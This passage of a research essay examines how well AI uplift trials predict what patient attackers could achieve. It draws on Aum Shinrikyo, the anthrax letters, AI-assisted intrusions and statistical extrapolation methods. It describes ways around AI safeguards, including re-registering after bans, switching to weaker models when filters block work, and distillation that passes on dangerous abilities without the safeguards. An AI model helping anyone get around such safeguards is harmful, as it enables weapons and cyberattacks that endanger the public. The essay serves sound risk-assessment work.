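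According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Aum set up its biological laboratories in March and April 1990 and almost immediately sprayed what they produced around Tokyo. That autumn, police arrested three leaders over a land purchase, and the cult dismantled its weapons facilities because it expected a raid. It resumed biological work in 1992 with a different bacterium and carried out more attacks in 1993, none of which seems to have harmed anyone. The programme spanned more than three years, but by this account it was idle for at least one of them.

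Lack of time does not explain the failure well. Aum probably never had a dangerous strain, and other bacteria contaminated its cultures. Its product had no effect on test mice, but the cult sprayed it anyway. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the American think tank CNAS, adds that senior members exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader. A chatbot might have pointed out some of the mistakes, but the cult could have ignored its advice, as it did the mouse tests.

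Aum's chemical programme succeeded where its biological programme had failed. The cult made the nerve agent sarin in 1993 and killed 20 people with it in 1994 and 1995. Richard Danzig, who led the research for the CNAS report, explained the difference by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". The cult could also buy the equipment and materials for sarin on the open market. But its chief chemist had a degree in organic chemistry, while its chief biologist worked outside his specialty, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the field and how much from the staff.

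Danzig called the police's pursuit of Aum remarkably lax, but even occasional police action made the cult suspend its weapons work several times. An attacker can therefore spend far less time working than the length of the project suggests. Someone who works on a project 15 hours a week for half a year puts in 390 hours, only two and a half times as many as participants had at Active Site.

### The anthrax letters

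In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American media organizations and two senators. At least 22 people became infected and five died. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, acted alone. He died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

Investigators identified two periods in which the sender could have prepared and posted the letters, 11 to 18 September and 1 to 8 October. Shortly before each mailing, Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory at night and at weekends. If the Department of Justice is right, a trained person needed about a week for each batch. But Ivins had spent more than 20 years on anthrax vaccines, and since 1997 had kept the spores that investigators considered the source.

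The scientific evidence cannot confirm this timetable. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) estimates that preparing the material could have taken from two or three days to several months, and draws no firm conclusion about the skill required. It also finds the link between the material and Ivins's spores weaker than the Department of Justice had stated.

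A short trial in a well-equipped laboratory would be fairly realistic for an insider like the one the Department of Justice describes, but using novices as participants would be unrealistic.

### Intrusions carried out with AI

Hackers who use AI leave records on the developer's computers, so their timelines are often more precise. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and gives durations for several of them.

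| Operation | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| Stealing login sessions for more than 40 organizations | About 34 hours |
| Attacking roughly 30 AI companies in turn | About 4 days |
| One activist's campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks | About a month |

The three-hour takeover would have fit within the time RAND's trial allowed, but the three hours are counted from when the attacker already had a way in. They exclude preparation such as that of one member of the same criminal network, who had downloaded 1.8 million phone apps and searched them for credentials. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so slow or failed attacks are probably underrepresented.

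Attackers can also move on when a target is too difficult. The activist pursued 42 organizations and got into at least 14. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into any one target within eight hours. If the attacker tries 42 targets and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is 88%. If AI doubles the chance per target to 10%, the chance of at least one success rises only to 99%, but the expected number of victims rises from about two to four. A trial with one fixed target measures the chance per target but doesn't capture the advantage of being able to choose among targets.

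Some attackers get months of work out of AI without working those months themselves. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose agents kept looking for software vulnerabilities while the group's members were away. One of the group's automated searches produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. In November 2025, Anthropic had reported a similar method in a campaign it suspected was state-sponsored. By September 2026, it had found the method among every kind of attacker it investigated. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data.

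Anthropic uses "uplift" for the extra harm done with AI, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This assessment has no control arm, so nobody knows how well these attackers would have done without a model. Anthropic's judgement that such campaigns would until recently have required many skilled people is plausible but not based on measurement.

### Why access is not unlimited

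Most people use the strongest models on the developer's computers, where the developer can charge for every request, monitor what people ask and ban them. These limits restrict users, but people can get around them. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a service that gave virologists and other scientists access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it, but the operator was back within days.

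A ban has little effect if returning is that easy. If an account has, say, a 3% chance of being banned each day, it lasts 33 days on average. If replacing it then takes three days, the user is without access only about 8% of the time. Cost may not be much of a limit either, since the activist ran the entire month-long campaign on access stolen from paying customers.

Safeguards can still determine which model an attacker gets. In another case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. By comparison, the average AI user in Active Site's trial sent about 850 prompts in eight weeks. But Anthropic's filters blocked the dangerous parts of the researcher's work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that these two models gave mostly clerical help. It does not claim that this researcher,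 or the other scientists in its biology cases, intended harm.

Only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, and in that case a company was copying a model's abilities. A trial that offers the newest model without safeguards may therefore give participants better AI than many real attackers can get at the time.

Open-weight models remove most of these limits. Anyone who downloads one can run it on their own or rented computers, with no developer to monitor requests or close the account. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. If the gap is six months, someone who starts a year-long project today will have an open-weight model as good as today's best hosted one for the second half of the project. A trial of an unrestricted hosted model would then be a reasonable guide to the help anyone could get from an open-weight model six months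 later.

The gap may stay short because companies can train their models on the answers of stronger ones. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers, some of which release open-weight models, of doing this covertly with Claude. Its research suggests that such training can pass on dangerous abilities without the safeguards. Outsiders cannot fully check the accusation because Anthropic, which competes with these companies, has published totals and selected examples rather than the underlying records.

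### What trials withhold and what they supply

Trial participants lack some things an attacker might have and have others that an attacker would struggle to get. Most of these conditions affect both arms, so one that raises success rates does not necessarily raise uplift. The table shows the likely direction of the error when researchers apply a trial's result to a real attacker.

| Condition of the trial | Likely error in measured uplift |
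|---|---|
| No months of extra work | Too low if AI raises the ceiling, too high for a patient attacker if AI only saves time |
| Little practice with AI | Too low |
| No later models | Too low |
| No collaborators | Unknown |
| Free laboratory and materials | Too high in percentage points, unknown as a ratio |
| Safety training | Perhaps slightly too low |
| Pay and fixed hours | Unknown |
| No need for secrecy | Unknown |

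The choice of measure matters when a trial gives participants a free laboratory. Suppose that 10% of people with a laboratory succeed without AI and 30% with it, but only one attacker in ten can get a laboratory and the rest fail. Among all attackers, the success rates are then 1% and 3%. The risk ratio is still 3, but the risk difference has fallen from 20 percentage points to 2. A trial that gives everyone a laboratory also cannot measure whether AI helps attackers get one. If AI doubled their chance of doing so, the success rate with AI would be 6% and the risk ratio 6.

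Participants also receive a clear goal that the researchers know is achievable. Aum had to decide what to make and how, and apparently decided badly. AI could help attackers with such decisions or encourage a hopeless plan, so a trial in which researchers make the decisions could underestimate or overestimate uplift.

The effect of collaborators is equally uncertain. A friend with laboratory experience could answer many of the questions people ask a chatbot, leaving less for AI to add, but could also spot bad advice, making the chatbot more useful. Active Site's participants worked alone, so they had neither kind of help.

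Participants in both arms learn things from safety training that AI might otherwise have taught them, so the training could slightly reduce the measured effect. But it also prevents accidents. Bleek thinks that if Aum had produced a dangerous agent, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it.

Paying volunteers may keep some from dropping out, but few are as persistent as Aum, which returned to biological weapons repeatedly after failing. If AI helps partly by keeping discouraged people going, as RAND suspects it did for novice hackers, a trial with ordinary volunteers will overstate how much AI helps someone who would never have given up.

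Secrecy can increase or reduce the uplift an attacker gets from a model. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to bioweapons* that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge within a covert programme, because people cannot talk freely or learn from outsiders. A model could replace some of those conversations, so a trial without secrecy could understate uplift. But using a hosted model creates a record that the developer can pass to the police, and an attacker who avoids AI for that reason gets no uplift.

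### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how a healthy culture looks or how firmly to handle it. If making biological weapons depends on tacit knowledge, a novice could question a chatbot for years and still fail, because the chatbot can only pass on what someone can express.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the best-known advocate of this view, argues that written procedures contain only part of what scientists know, and that much of the rest passes between people who work side by side. Some of it is spread across a team, so no single member knows all of it. In a later book, she points to the Soviet programme, which lasted about 60 years and cost an estimated $35 billion but achieved less than that spending might suggest. A summary of her views by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, applies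 the argument to AI, on the grounds that new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve.

The history of state programmes is weaker evidence about small groups than it may seem, because states wanted weapons they could produce in quantity, store, and deliver by bomb or missile. Each of these requirements added ways to fail.

Scientists at SecureBio replied in October 2026 with *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four others, 2026). They object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty, and they estimate how long each takes to learn. The last column below compares their estimates with Active Site's eight weeks.

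| Skill | Estimated time to learn | Could a novice learn it in eight weeks? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without | Yes |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months | Perhaps |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months | Perhaps |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years | Unlikely |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years | No |

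Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. To show that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual competition to engineer organisms. However, most of these people had teachers, which someone working in secret might not have.

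Active Site's results fit the estimates quite well. Half the participants in each arm could measure liquids accurately within three days, but very few completed the three core tasks in eight weeks. By these estimates, the trial ended about when some novices would have begun to complete a whole procedure, so the low success rates are weak evidence of a permanent barrier.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills, but those skills were in chemistry, where Aum also succeeded. Brent and McKelvey also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. They tested the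 guidance for accuracy but didn't test whether a novice could use it in a lab, which is the point in dispute.

The two sides disagree mainly about which skills an attacker needs. If basic skills are enough, many novices could learn them in a few months from videos and practice, and AI would mostly save them time. If an attacker needs expert judgement, most novices will fail without help, but a model that could supply that judgement would increase what they can achieve. So someone who rejects the tacit knowledge barrier has reason to see biological weapons as more accessible, but not necessarily to see AI as more important.

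### Novices or trained people

Most uplift trials focus on novices, but there is a good case for testing trained people first. They know what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so they may benefit from a new model before beginners do, and a trial with them could give earlier warning. They also need less time, so a short trial better reflects what they would do outside it. More of them should succeed, which reduces the floor effect.

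The scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases were not novices either. But these cases are a poor guide to who is attempting misuse, because the company's filters are designed mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, and it has searched specifically for activity linked to certain state institutions.

Both sides can cite Aum as evidence. Its chief biologist had too much laboratory experience to qualify as a novice in Active Site's trial, yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classes the programme's staff as novices because they lacked practical expertise in the work they were attempting. The most useful people to test may be those with real training in a neighbouring field, because they have specific gaps that a model could fill.

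The argument for worrying about novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would carry out a mass attack if able to, regardless of education. That makes 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If trained attackers succeeded 20% of the time, novices would pose as large a threat by succeeding only one time in 7,500. To rule out a rate that high, researchers would need about 22,500 novices in the AI arm and no successes. No feasible trial is that large, so if numbers are the reason to worry about novices, a trial can't provide complete reassurance.

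Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report on an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts. These respondents also saw the main danger of AI as lowering the barrier for less capable groups and states. The survey records how experts judge the threat but doesn't measure how much AI helps these groups and states.

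Trained people don't always benefit most. They seemed to in OpenAI's biology trial, but novices seemed to gain more in RAND's hacking trial, and an agent that does most of the work could widen that gap. The better group to test may therefore differ between biology and hacking.

Many people fall in between. At the 2022 rate, American institutions would award about 2.6 million biology degrees in 20 years, 13 times the number of people with doctorates in the example. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds develop weapons. Biology graduates with a year or two of laboratory experience would be a sensible group for the next wet-lab trial, because they would spend less of the eight weeks learning to handle equipment and more on the steps where most of Active Site's novices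 failed.

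## How to extrapolate to an attacker with more time

No uplift trial has lasted nearly as long as Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme, and none is likely to. Estimating what AI adds for an attacker with a year therefore requires extrapolating from trials that lasted hours or weeks. The table lists the main methods.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the time-to-success curve | When each participant succeeded or left | The curve keeps its shape after the trial ends |
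| Combine results from separate steps | How many people pass each step | AI's effect on one step carries over to people who passed the others |
| Substitute a newer model at a bottleneck | Where people failed, and how often newer models avoid the mistake | Nothing else changes |
| Link trials through benchmark or agent scores | Several trials, and scores for old and new models | Uplift rises with the score in a stable way |
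| Ask forecasters | Estimates from informed people | Their errors are small or predictable |
| Add a safety margin | A confidence or credible interval | The interval is wide enough to cover what the trial left out |

### Extending the curve

Researchers extend a time-to-success curve by fitting an equation to each arm's results, such as the earlier one with a speed and a ceiling, and using it to estimate the success rate at a later date. This is the only method on the list that deals with working time directly, but it needs many successes.

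In Active Site's trial, nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, at a rate of about 1.8 a week from the end of the third week. If completions had continued at that rate until six months after the start, about 41 participants (27%) would have finished. If the rate had instead halved every four weeks after the trial ended, about 19 (12%) would have finished. Nine completions are too few to show which estimate is closer to the truth. Four of the nine people had AI and five did not, and groups that small provide even less evidence about how AI's effect would change with more time.

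As a precaution, researchers can fit several equations and publish every one that fits about equally well. If the equations give similar predictions at twice the length of the trial but different ones at five times, readers know roughly how far they can trust them. On cell culture, the core task with the most successes at Active Site, two plausible explanations lead to opposite predictions about whether the gap would grow or shrink after eight weeks.

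Extending the curve also assumes that the trial's other conditions stay the same. The extended curve describes volunteers who keep coming to the same laboratory for four hours a day, do not study at home, and use models from mid-2025.

### Using partial progress

When few people finish, researchers can measure AI's effect at an earlier milestone that many people reach and assume that the effect persists to the end. Hong and colleagues reason that people who get further in the time available may be more likely to finish eventually.

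Their own results allow a test, because they registered a milestone for each task in advance.

| Task | Risk ratio at the milestone | Risk ratio at completion |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Cloning | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.97 | 1.58 |

For cloning, the milestone suggested the opposite effect from the final results. For virus production, it showed no effect, although the final results favoured AI. All these ratios have wide intervals, so chance could explain the mismatches. But researchers use milestones because the numbers are small, which is also when the method is least reliable.

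### Why ratios need not multiply

Multiplying AI's effect across the steps of an attack can overstate its effect on the whole attack. Hong and colleagues estimate a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task. Three such tasks would give 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42, or about 2.9, which would mean that AI nearly triples the chance of completing all three. The same statistical model gives only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35, so the multiplied figure is above the whole interval.

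The chance of completing tasks A, B and C is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

so the overall ratio is the product of AI's effects at each stage among people who got that far. The figure of 1.42 is an effect among everyone who starts, and it may not apply to the people who remain.

Suppose one person in five can do laboratory work and passes each task half the time, while everyone else always fails. Without AI, 10% of people pass any given task and 2.5% pass all three. AI could raise the success rate on a single task to 14.2%, which is 1.42 times the rate without AI, in two different ways.

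| What AI does | Pass one task | Pass all three | Ratio for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control arm) | 10% | 2.5% | |
| Raises capable people's pass rate from 50% to 71% | 14.2% | 7.2% | 2.86 |
| Raises the share of capable people from 20% to 28.4% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 1.42 |

The ratios for individual tasks multiply if AI makes every task easier, but not if it turns some incapable people into capable ones, because that benefit occurs only once. Results for single tasks cannot distinguish these two cases.

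The same rule explains Active Site's actual result. AI's ratio was 1.25 for cell culture, 1.23 for virus production among people who had succeeded at cell culture, and 0.51 for cloning among people who had done both. The product is 0.79, the ratio observed in the trial. The 0.51 is mostly noise, because it comes from 4 of 14 people with AI and 5 of 9 without it. Multiplying the published ratios for the three tasks gives 1.6 instead, but that counts cell culture twice, because nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture.

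Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can understate risk. In the control arm, 18.4% of participants completed cloning and 11.8% produced the virus. If the two outcomes were independent, 2.2% would have done both, but 6.6% did, because the same able people tended to succeed at several tasks. A risk estimate that multiplies the rates for ten steps could therefore be far too low.

Ratios can also imply success rates above 100%. In the control arm, 78% could measure liquids accurately, so a ratio of 1.42 would put the AI arm at 110%. Cubing the ratio also increases the uncertainty. The interval around 1.42 runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which becomes 0.4 to 18 when cubed.

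The estimate of 1.32 is lower than 1.42 partly because it covers the tasks people actually attempted, including cloning, where AI users did slightly worse. If newer models give better advice on cloning, neither estimate applies to them.

### Substituting a newer model at a bottleneck

Researchers can estimate the effect of better advice if they know where the old advice failed. The number of successes equals the number of people who attempt the task, times the share who use a workable plan, times the share of those who carry it out successfully. For cloning in Active Site's AI arm, the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives

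60 × 29/60 × 12/29 = 12

If a newer model had given all 60 a workable design and 41% had still succeeded at the bench, about 25 of the 77 people in the arm would have completed cloning, or 32% instead of 16%. The control arm's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.8, and the model arm would have led by 14 percentage points instead of trailing by 3.

The 41% is the weak point, because the 31 people with unworkable designs may also have been less careful or less able, and a good design would not make them as skilled in the lab as the others. The table shows how much the answer depends on how well they would have done with workable designs.

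| Success rate of the other 31 with a workable design | Successes in the AI arm (of 77) | Risk ratio against the control arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 0.85 |
| 7% | 14 | 1.0 |
| 21% (half the observed rate) | 18 | 1.3 |
| 41% (the observed rate) | 25 | 1.8 |

It seems likely that bad designs prevented at least two or three successes in the AI arm, which would be enough to explain its deficit. It is much less certain that good designs would have given that arm a large lead. Even without the selection problem, the rate's confidence interval runs from 26% to 59%, or 16 to 35 successes.

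The control arm's 18% is the right baseline for a repeat of the trial with a newer model, because the new model would change only the AI arm. A longer trial would need a new baseline, since people without AI would also have more time to find and correct their mistakes.

Improving success at one task raises overall completion only as far as the other tasks allow. Only 14 people in the AI arm produced the virus, so perfect advice on cloning alone could have raised the number who completed all three core tasks from four to at most 14. If cloning success had doubled among those 14, as it does for the whole arm in the optimistic case, about eight people would have completed all three.

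Researchers also need the right accuracy figure for the newer model. GPT-6 Astra passes 27% of the protocol tasks in *BenchBench-Cloning*. Replacing 29/60 with 27% in the formula gives fewer than seven successes, which would wrongly imply that a model from late 2026 would do more harm than those of 2025. The two figures are not interchangeable because the benchmark requires a complete protocol instead of one decision. By contrast, in SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks.

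The accuracy figure should therefore come from the decision participants faced, using their own prompts. It should also count wrong answers that novices would accept, since failed plans in *BenchBench-Cloning* typically read as complete and well reasoned.

### Linking trials through benchmarks and agents

If researchers had run trials with many models, they could plot each model's uplift against its benchmark score and use the trend to estimate a new model's uplift. But biology has only one large wet-lab trial, which isn't enough to show how uplift changes with benchmark score.

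Desk trials would supply more data points, but they don't measure laboratory performance. Scale AI found that novices with AI beat trained experts on several biology benchmarks, but novices using models from about the same time gained little in Active Site's laboratory trial. A link between benchmark scores and desk trial results would not have accounted for whatever caused this difference.

The benchmark must also still separate strong models from weaker ones. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, use item response theory, which places models and questions on one scale. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

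1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Two models with abilities of 2 and 4 would score 98.2% and 99.8% on a question of difficulty −2, so the question hardly distinguishes them. On a question of difficulty 3, they would score 27% and 73%. Ellison and colleagues find that many questions in current benchmarks are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real risks. An average over all the questions would hide much of this progress, so the hard questions, or an ability estimate based on them, are a better basis for linking trials.

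In hacking, researchers can replace the benchmark with an agent's results on the trial's own tasks, so they don't have to compare different tests. But the relationship between a model's ability and its users' success can change suddenly when the form of AI changes. RAND's participants almost never completed the harder challenges with chatbots. A few months later, Sperisen and colleagues found that an agent solved them all, which no modest extrapolation from RAND's results would have predicted. An agent's score on its own is most useful where the user has little left to do. It is less useful for laboratory work because it doesn't measure the person's manual skill.

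### Forecasts and safety margins

Researchers show forecasters the trial's results, ask them to estimate success rates with more time or newer models, and usually take the median answer. Forecasters can consider factors that no equation includes, such as better tools, more practice and an attacker's determination.

The forecasters did poorly on Active Site's trial, where their median forecast for the AI arm was about five times the actual rate. They cut their estimates sharply after seeing the results, so dividing their next forecasts by five would be a mistake. Hong and colleagues point to a more general tendency for forecasters to overestimate effects in social science, but that evidence comes from ordinary interventions, not from a technology that improves every few months.

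Another drawback of forecasting what an attacker could do with a year of work is that nobody will ever be able to check the forecast. Researchers could ask the same forecasters to also predict something checkable, such as the results of a 16-week trial, and give more weight to the forecasts of those who get it right.

A safety margin requires less judgement. A developer or government acts on the upper end of the interval rather than the best estimate. Active Site interprets its result similarly, as giving some confidence that there was no large effect. The approach also gives developers a reason to pay for larger trials, since a small one leaves a high upper limit.

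A developer needs to choose in advance whether to use the risk difference or the risk ratio. Adding the upper limit of Active Site's risk difference to the control arm's success rate gives a success rate with AI of 13.5%, while multiplying the control arm's rate by the upper limit of the risk ratio gives 17%. If the threshold were 15%, a developer that chose after seeing these figures could pick the measure that put the result on the side it preferred.

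More seriously, a confidence interval accounts only for chance differences in who took part, not for more time, later models or better elicitation. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Even an upper limit of 5% on the harder challenges in RAND's trial would not have indicated that an agent would solve them all within months.

Adding an allowance for each missing factor soon produces numbers too large to be useful. Doubling the upper ratio of 2.62 once for extra time and again for newer models gives 10.5, which would raise the control arm's 6.6% to 69%. A margin that wide would require the strictest safeguards whatever the trial had found, so the trial's results would have no effect on which safeguards were chosen.

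The best way to extrapolate to an attacker with more time is probably to extend each arm's curve using several equations, use replayed prompts to correct for any known bottleneck, and show how the result changes with the least certain assumption. The resulting range of estimates will often be too wide to settle a decision, but it should still show which measurement would narrow it most.

### How developers turn results into decisions

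Developers do not seem to use anything so explicit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known types of weapon and use them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare expertise needed to develop new types. A well-funded team could then proceed without recruiting one of the few hundred or so specialists who have that expertise.

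Neither threshold specifies an uplift multiple, like the fivefold figure Anthropic used in 2025, or how long the attacker has. For CB-2, the policy does set a fixed baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This prevents a developer from passing a series of models that each add a little to the one before, but it makes no allowance for later models. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the decision still depends on judgement.

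According to *CB Threat Models*, a public summary, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview likely to have crossed the lower threshold. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

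For known weapons, Anthropic has in effect applied a safety margin by treating its models as dangerous even though no published laboratory trial has shown that they enable a novice to do the work. Another short trial with a null result would probably not change its safeguards, so the time cap matters less here than it might seem.

The cap matters more for the higher threshold, where Anthropic still has to show that its models fall short. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the human evaluations behind that judgement may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. If each expert had a one-in-five chance of finding the model's most dangerous contribution, nine experts would all miss it 13% of the time and three would all miss it 51% of the time. Giving each expert more hours would raise the chance that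 at least one of them finds it, as would adding more experts.

Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which can take later developments into account. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the August report as covering the absolute risk, the extra risk given that other companies' models exist, and future risks. The report covers the period up to 15 July and was published on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, so its information was already a month old. The discussion of future risks is useful, but it does not adjust any trial result for more time.

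OpenAI's commitment to watch for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices also doesn't specify a number of hours. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. OpenAI has begun to test longer work, but without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out, in simulation, laboratory work that would take several weeks, operating instruments and recovering from mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI says it does not yet have an "indicative threshold" for a concerning result.

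Google's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to allowing for later models. Its alert thresholds are meant to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The thresholds account for progress between tests, but they do not convert a result from an eight-hour or eight-week trial into an estimate for an attacker who has a year.

Safeguards complicate any such conversion. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, describes two versions of one model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for Mythos. Anyone estimating what a patient attacker could do therefore has to state which version the attacker gets and whether the safeguards would hold for as long as the attacker kept trying.

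### Trials twice a year

A trial long enough to reduce the need for extrapolation takes too long to inform a release. Luca Righetti of METR, who helped lead Active Site's trial, says companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its deployment. Four new frontier models came out during the trial.

Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to cover each model released in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year at the same price would cost $3.8 million. By comparison, benchmark costs were an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, a leading benchmark, and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark can be reused on new models, but models tend to beat it within months, which reduces this advantage. Righetti suggests that AI companies could pool the money or government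 institutes could run the trials, but sees a shortage of skilled staff, especially for operations, as a bigger obstacle than cost.

Results would still arrive after release. Active Site's paper came out six months after the last session. If future trials also took two months to run and six to publish, results for a model released the day a trial began would take eight months. A model released a day later might have to wait for the next trial, and its results would then take 14 months.

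Findings about AI may not last that long. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings were failures that newer models no longer make, and the cloning errors by Active Site's models were failures of this kind. The study tested models rather than people using them, so it doesn't measure how quickly an uplift result goes out of date, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a year-old null result that depended on bad advice from a model.

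Righetti answers the objection by arguing that many release decisions are partly reversible. If a trial shows high uplift from a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can strengthen its safeguards, and a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. This works only if the safeguards are ready beforehand, since they can take months to build. It also fails for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall, and when too much harm could occur before the next trial.

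Faster reporting would also help. Researchers could publish the main success rates within weeks and analyze the chat logs later. Righetti suggests running a continuous trial during periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, and researchers could update the results of such a trial every month.

### Designs that measure the effect of time

The most direct way to measure the effect of a deadline is to assign different deadlines at random. Researchers could give people 8 or 16 weeks, with or without AI, and compare the four groups. But they could get much of the same information from fewer people by giving everyone 16 weeks and recording progress at fixed checkpoints, including week 8.

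Suppose the success rate rises from 20% at week 8 to 30% at week 16 in the control arm, and from 40% to 45% in the AI arm. The gap between the arms shrinks by 5 percentage points, from 20 to 15. If 240 participants were split into four groups of 60, the estimate of that change would have a margin of error of about 23 points. If they were instead split into two groups of 120, all working for 16 weeks, the margin would be about 7 points. That margin is still too wide to establish a 5-point change, but it would rule out a large one.

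Checkpoints cannot show whether people behave differently because they know the deadline. Someone with 16 weeks may start with the hardest task or read for longer before starting, and so look worse at week 8 than someone whose deadline is week 8. To test this, a mixed design would give a random minority of participants the short period and the rest the long one. If the two groups did equally well at week 8, researchers could treat the checkpoint as a fair substitute for a deadline.

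A cheaper option is to end the trial as planned and then offer another eight weeks of paid work to a random half of the participants who have not succeeded. The researchers would pay for extra time only for people whose results are still uncertain. Some would decline, perhaps because they felt they were not making progress, so the analysis should include everyone who received the offer.

In desk trials, participants should not see the scores their drafts receive at each checkpoint, because this feedback would help them and an attacker with only a written plan would not have it. In a laboratory, the experiments themselves provide feedback, so researchers need only record when each one succeeds.

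Continuous recruitment could separate the effect of more time from the effect of later models. If everyone starts together, they all reach their sixteenth week with the newest model. If new people start every month, some will be in their second week when a model comes out and others in their fourteenth. Researchers can then compare people who have the same experience but different models, or the same model but different experience. Each monthly intake needs its own control arm, since January volunteers may differ from June volunteers. One month's intake would be too small to interpret alone, so precise results would still take a year or more.

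### What a trial has to report

Even a well-designed trial is of little use for extrapolation if it publishes only the final success rates. Hong and colleagues made their analysis code public, as well as time-to-success curves and counts for each step. Rodriguez and colleagues still needed notebooks and chat logs to discover how many people had used an unworkable design. Others can extrapolate from a trial if it reports, in confidence where necessary:

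- the time cap, the hours each person actually worked, the dates over which they worked, when each task became available and whether participants could study outside the sessions
- when each person succeeded at each task, or when and why they left
- which combinations of tasks each person completed, since separate success rates do not show how many people could do everything
- how many people in both arms reached each step, and which plan they used when they failed
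- the exact models, the dates on which they were available, the safeguards and tools, and how much each person used them
- the prompts people wrote, so that others can put them to newer models
- how the models performed on the same tasks without a person, where that is possible
- forecasts of the result, and the chosen method of extrapolation, both registered before anyone saw the data
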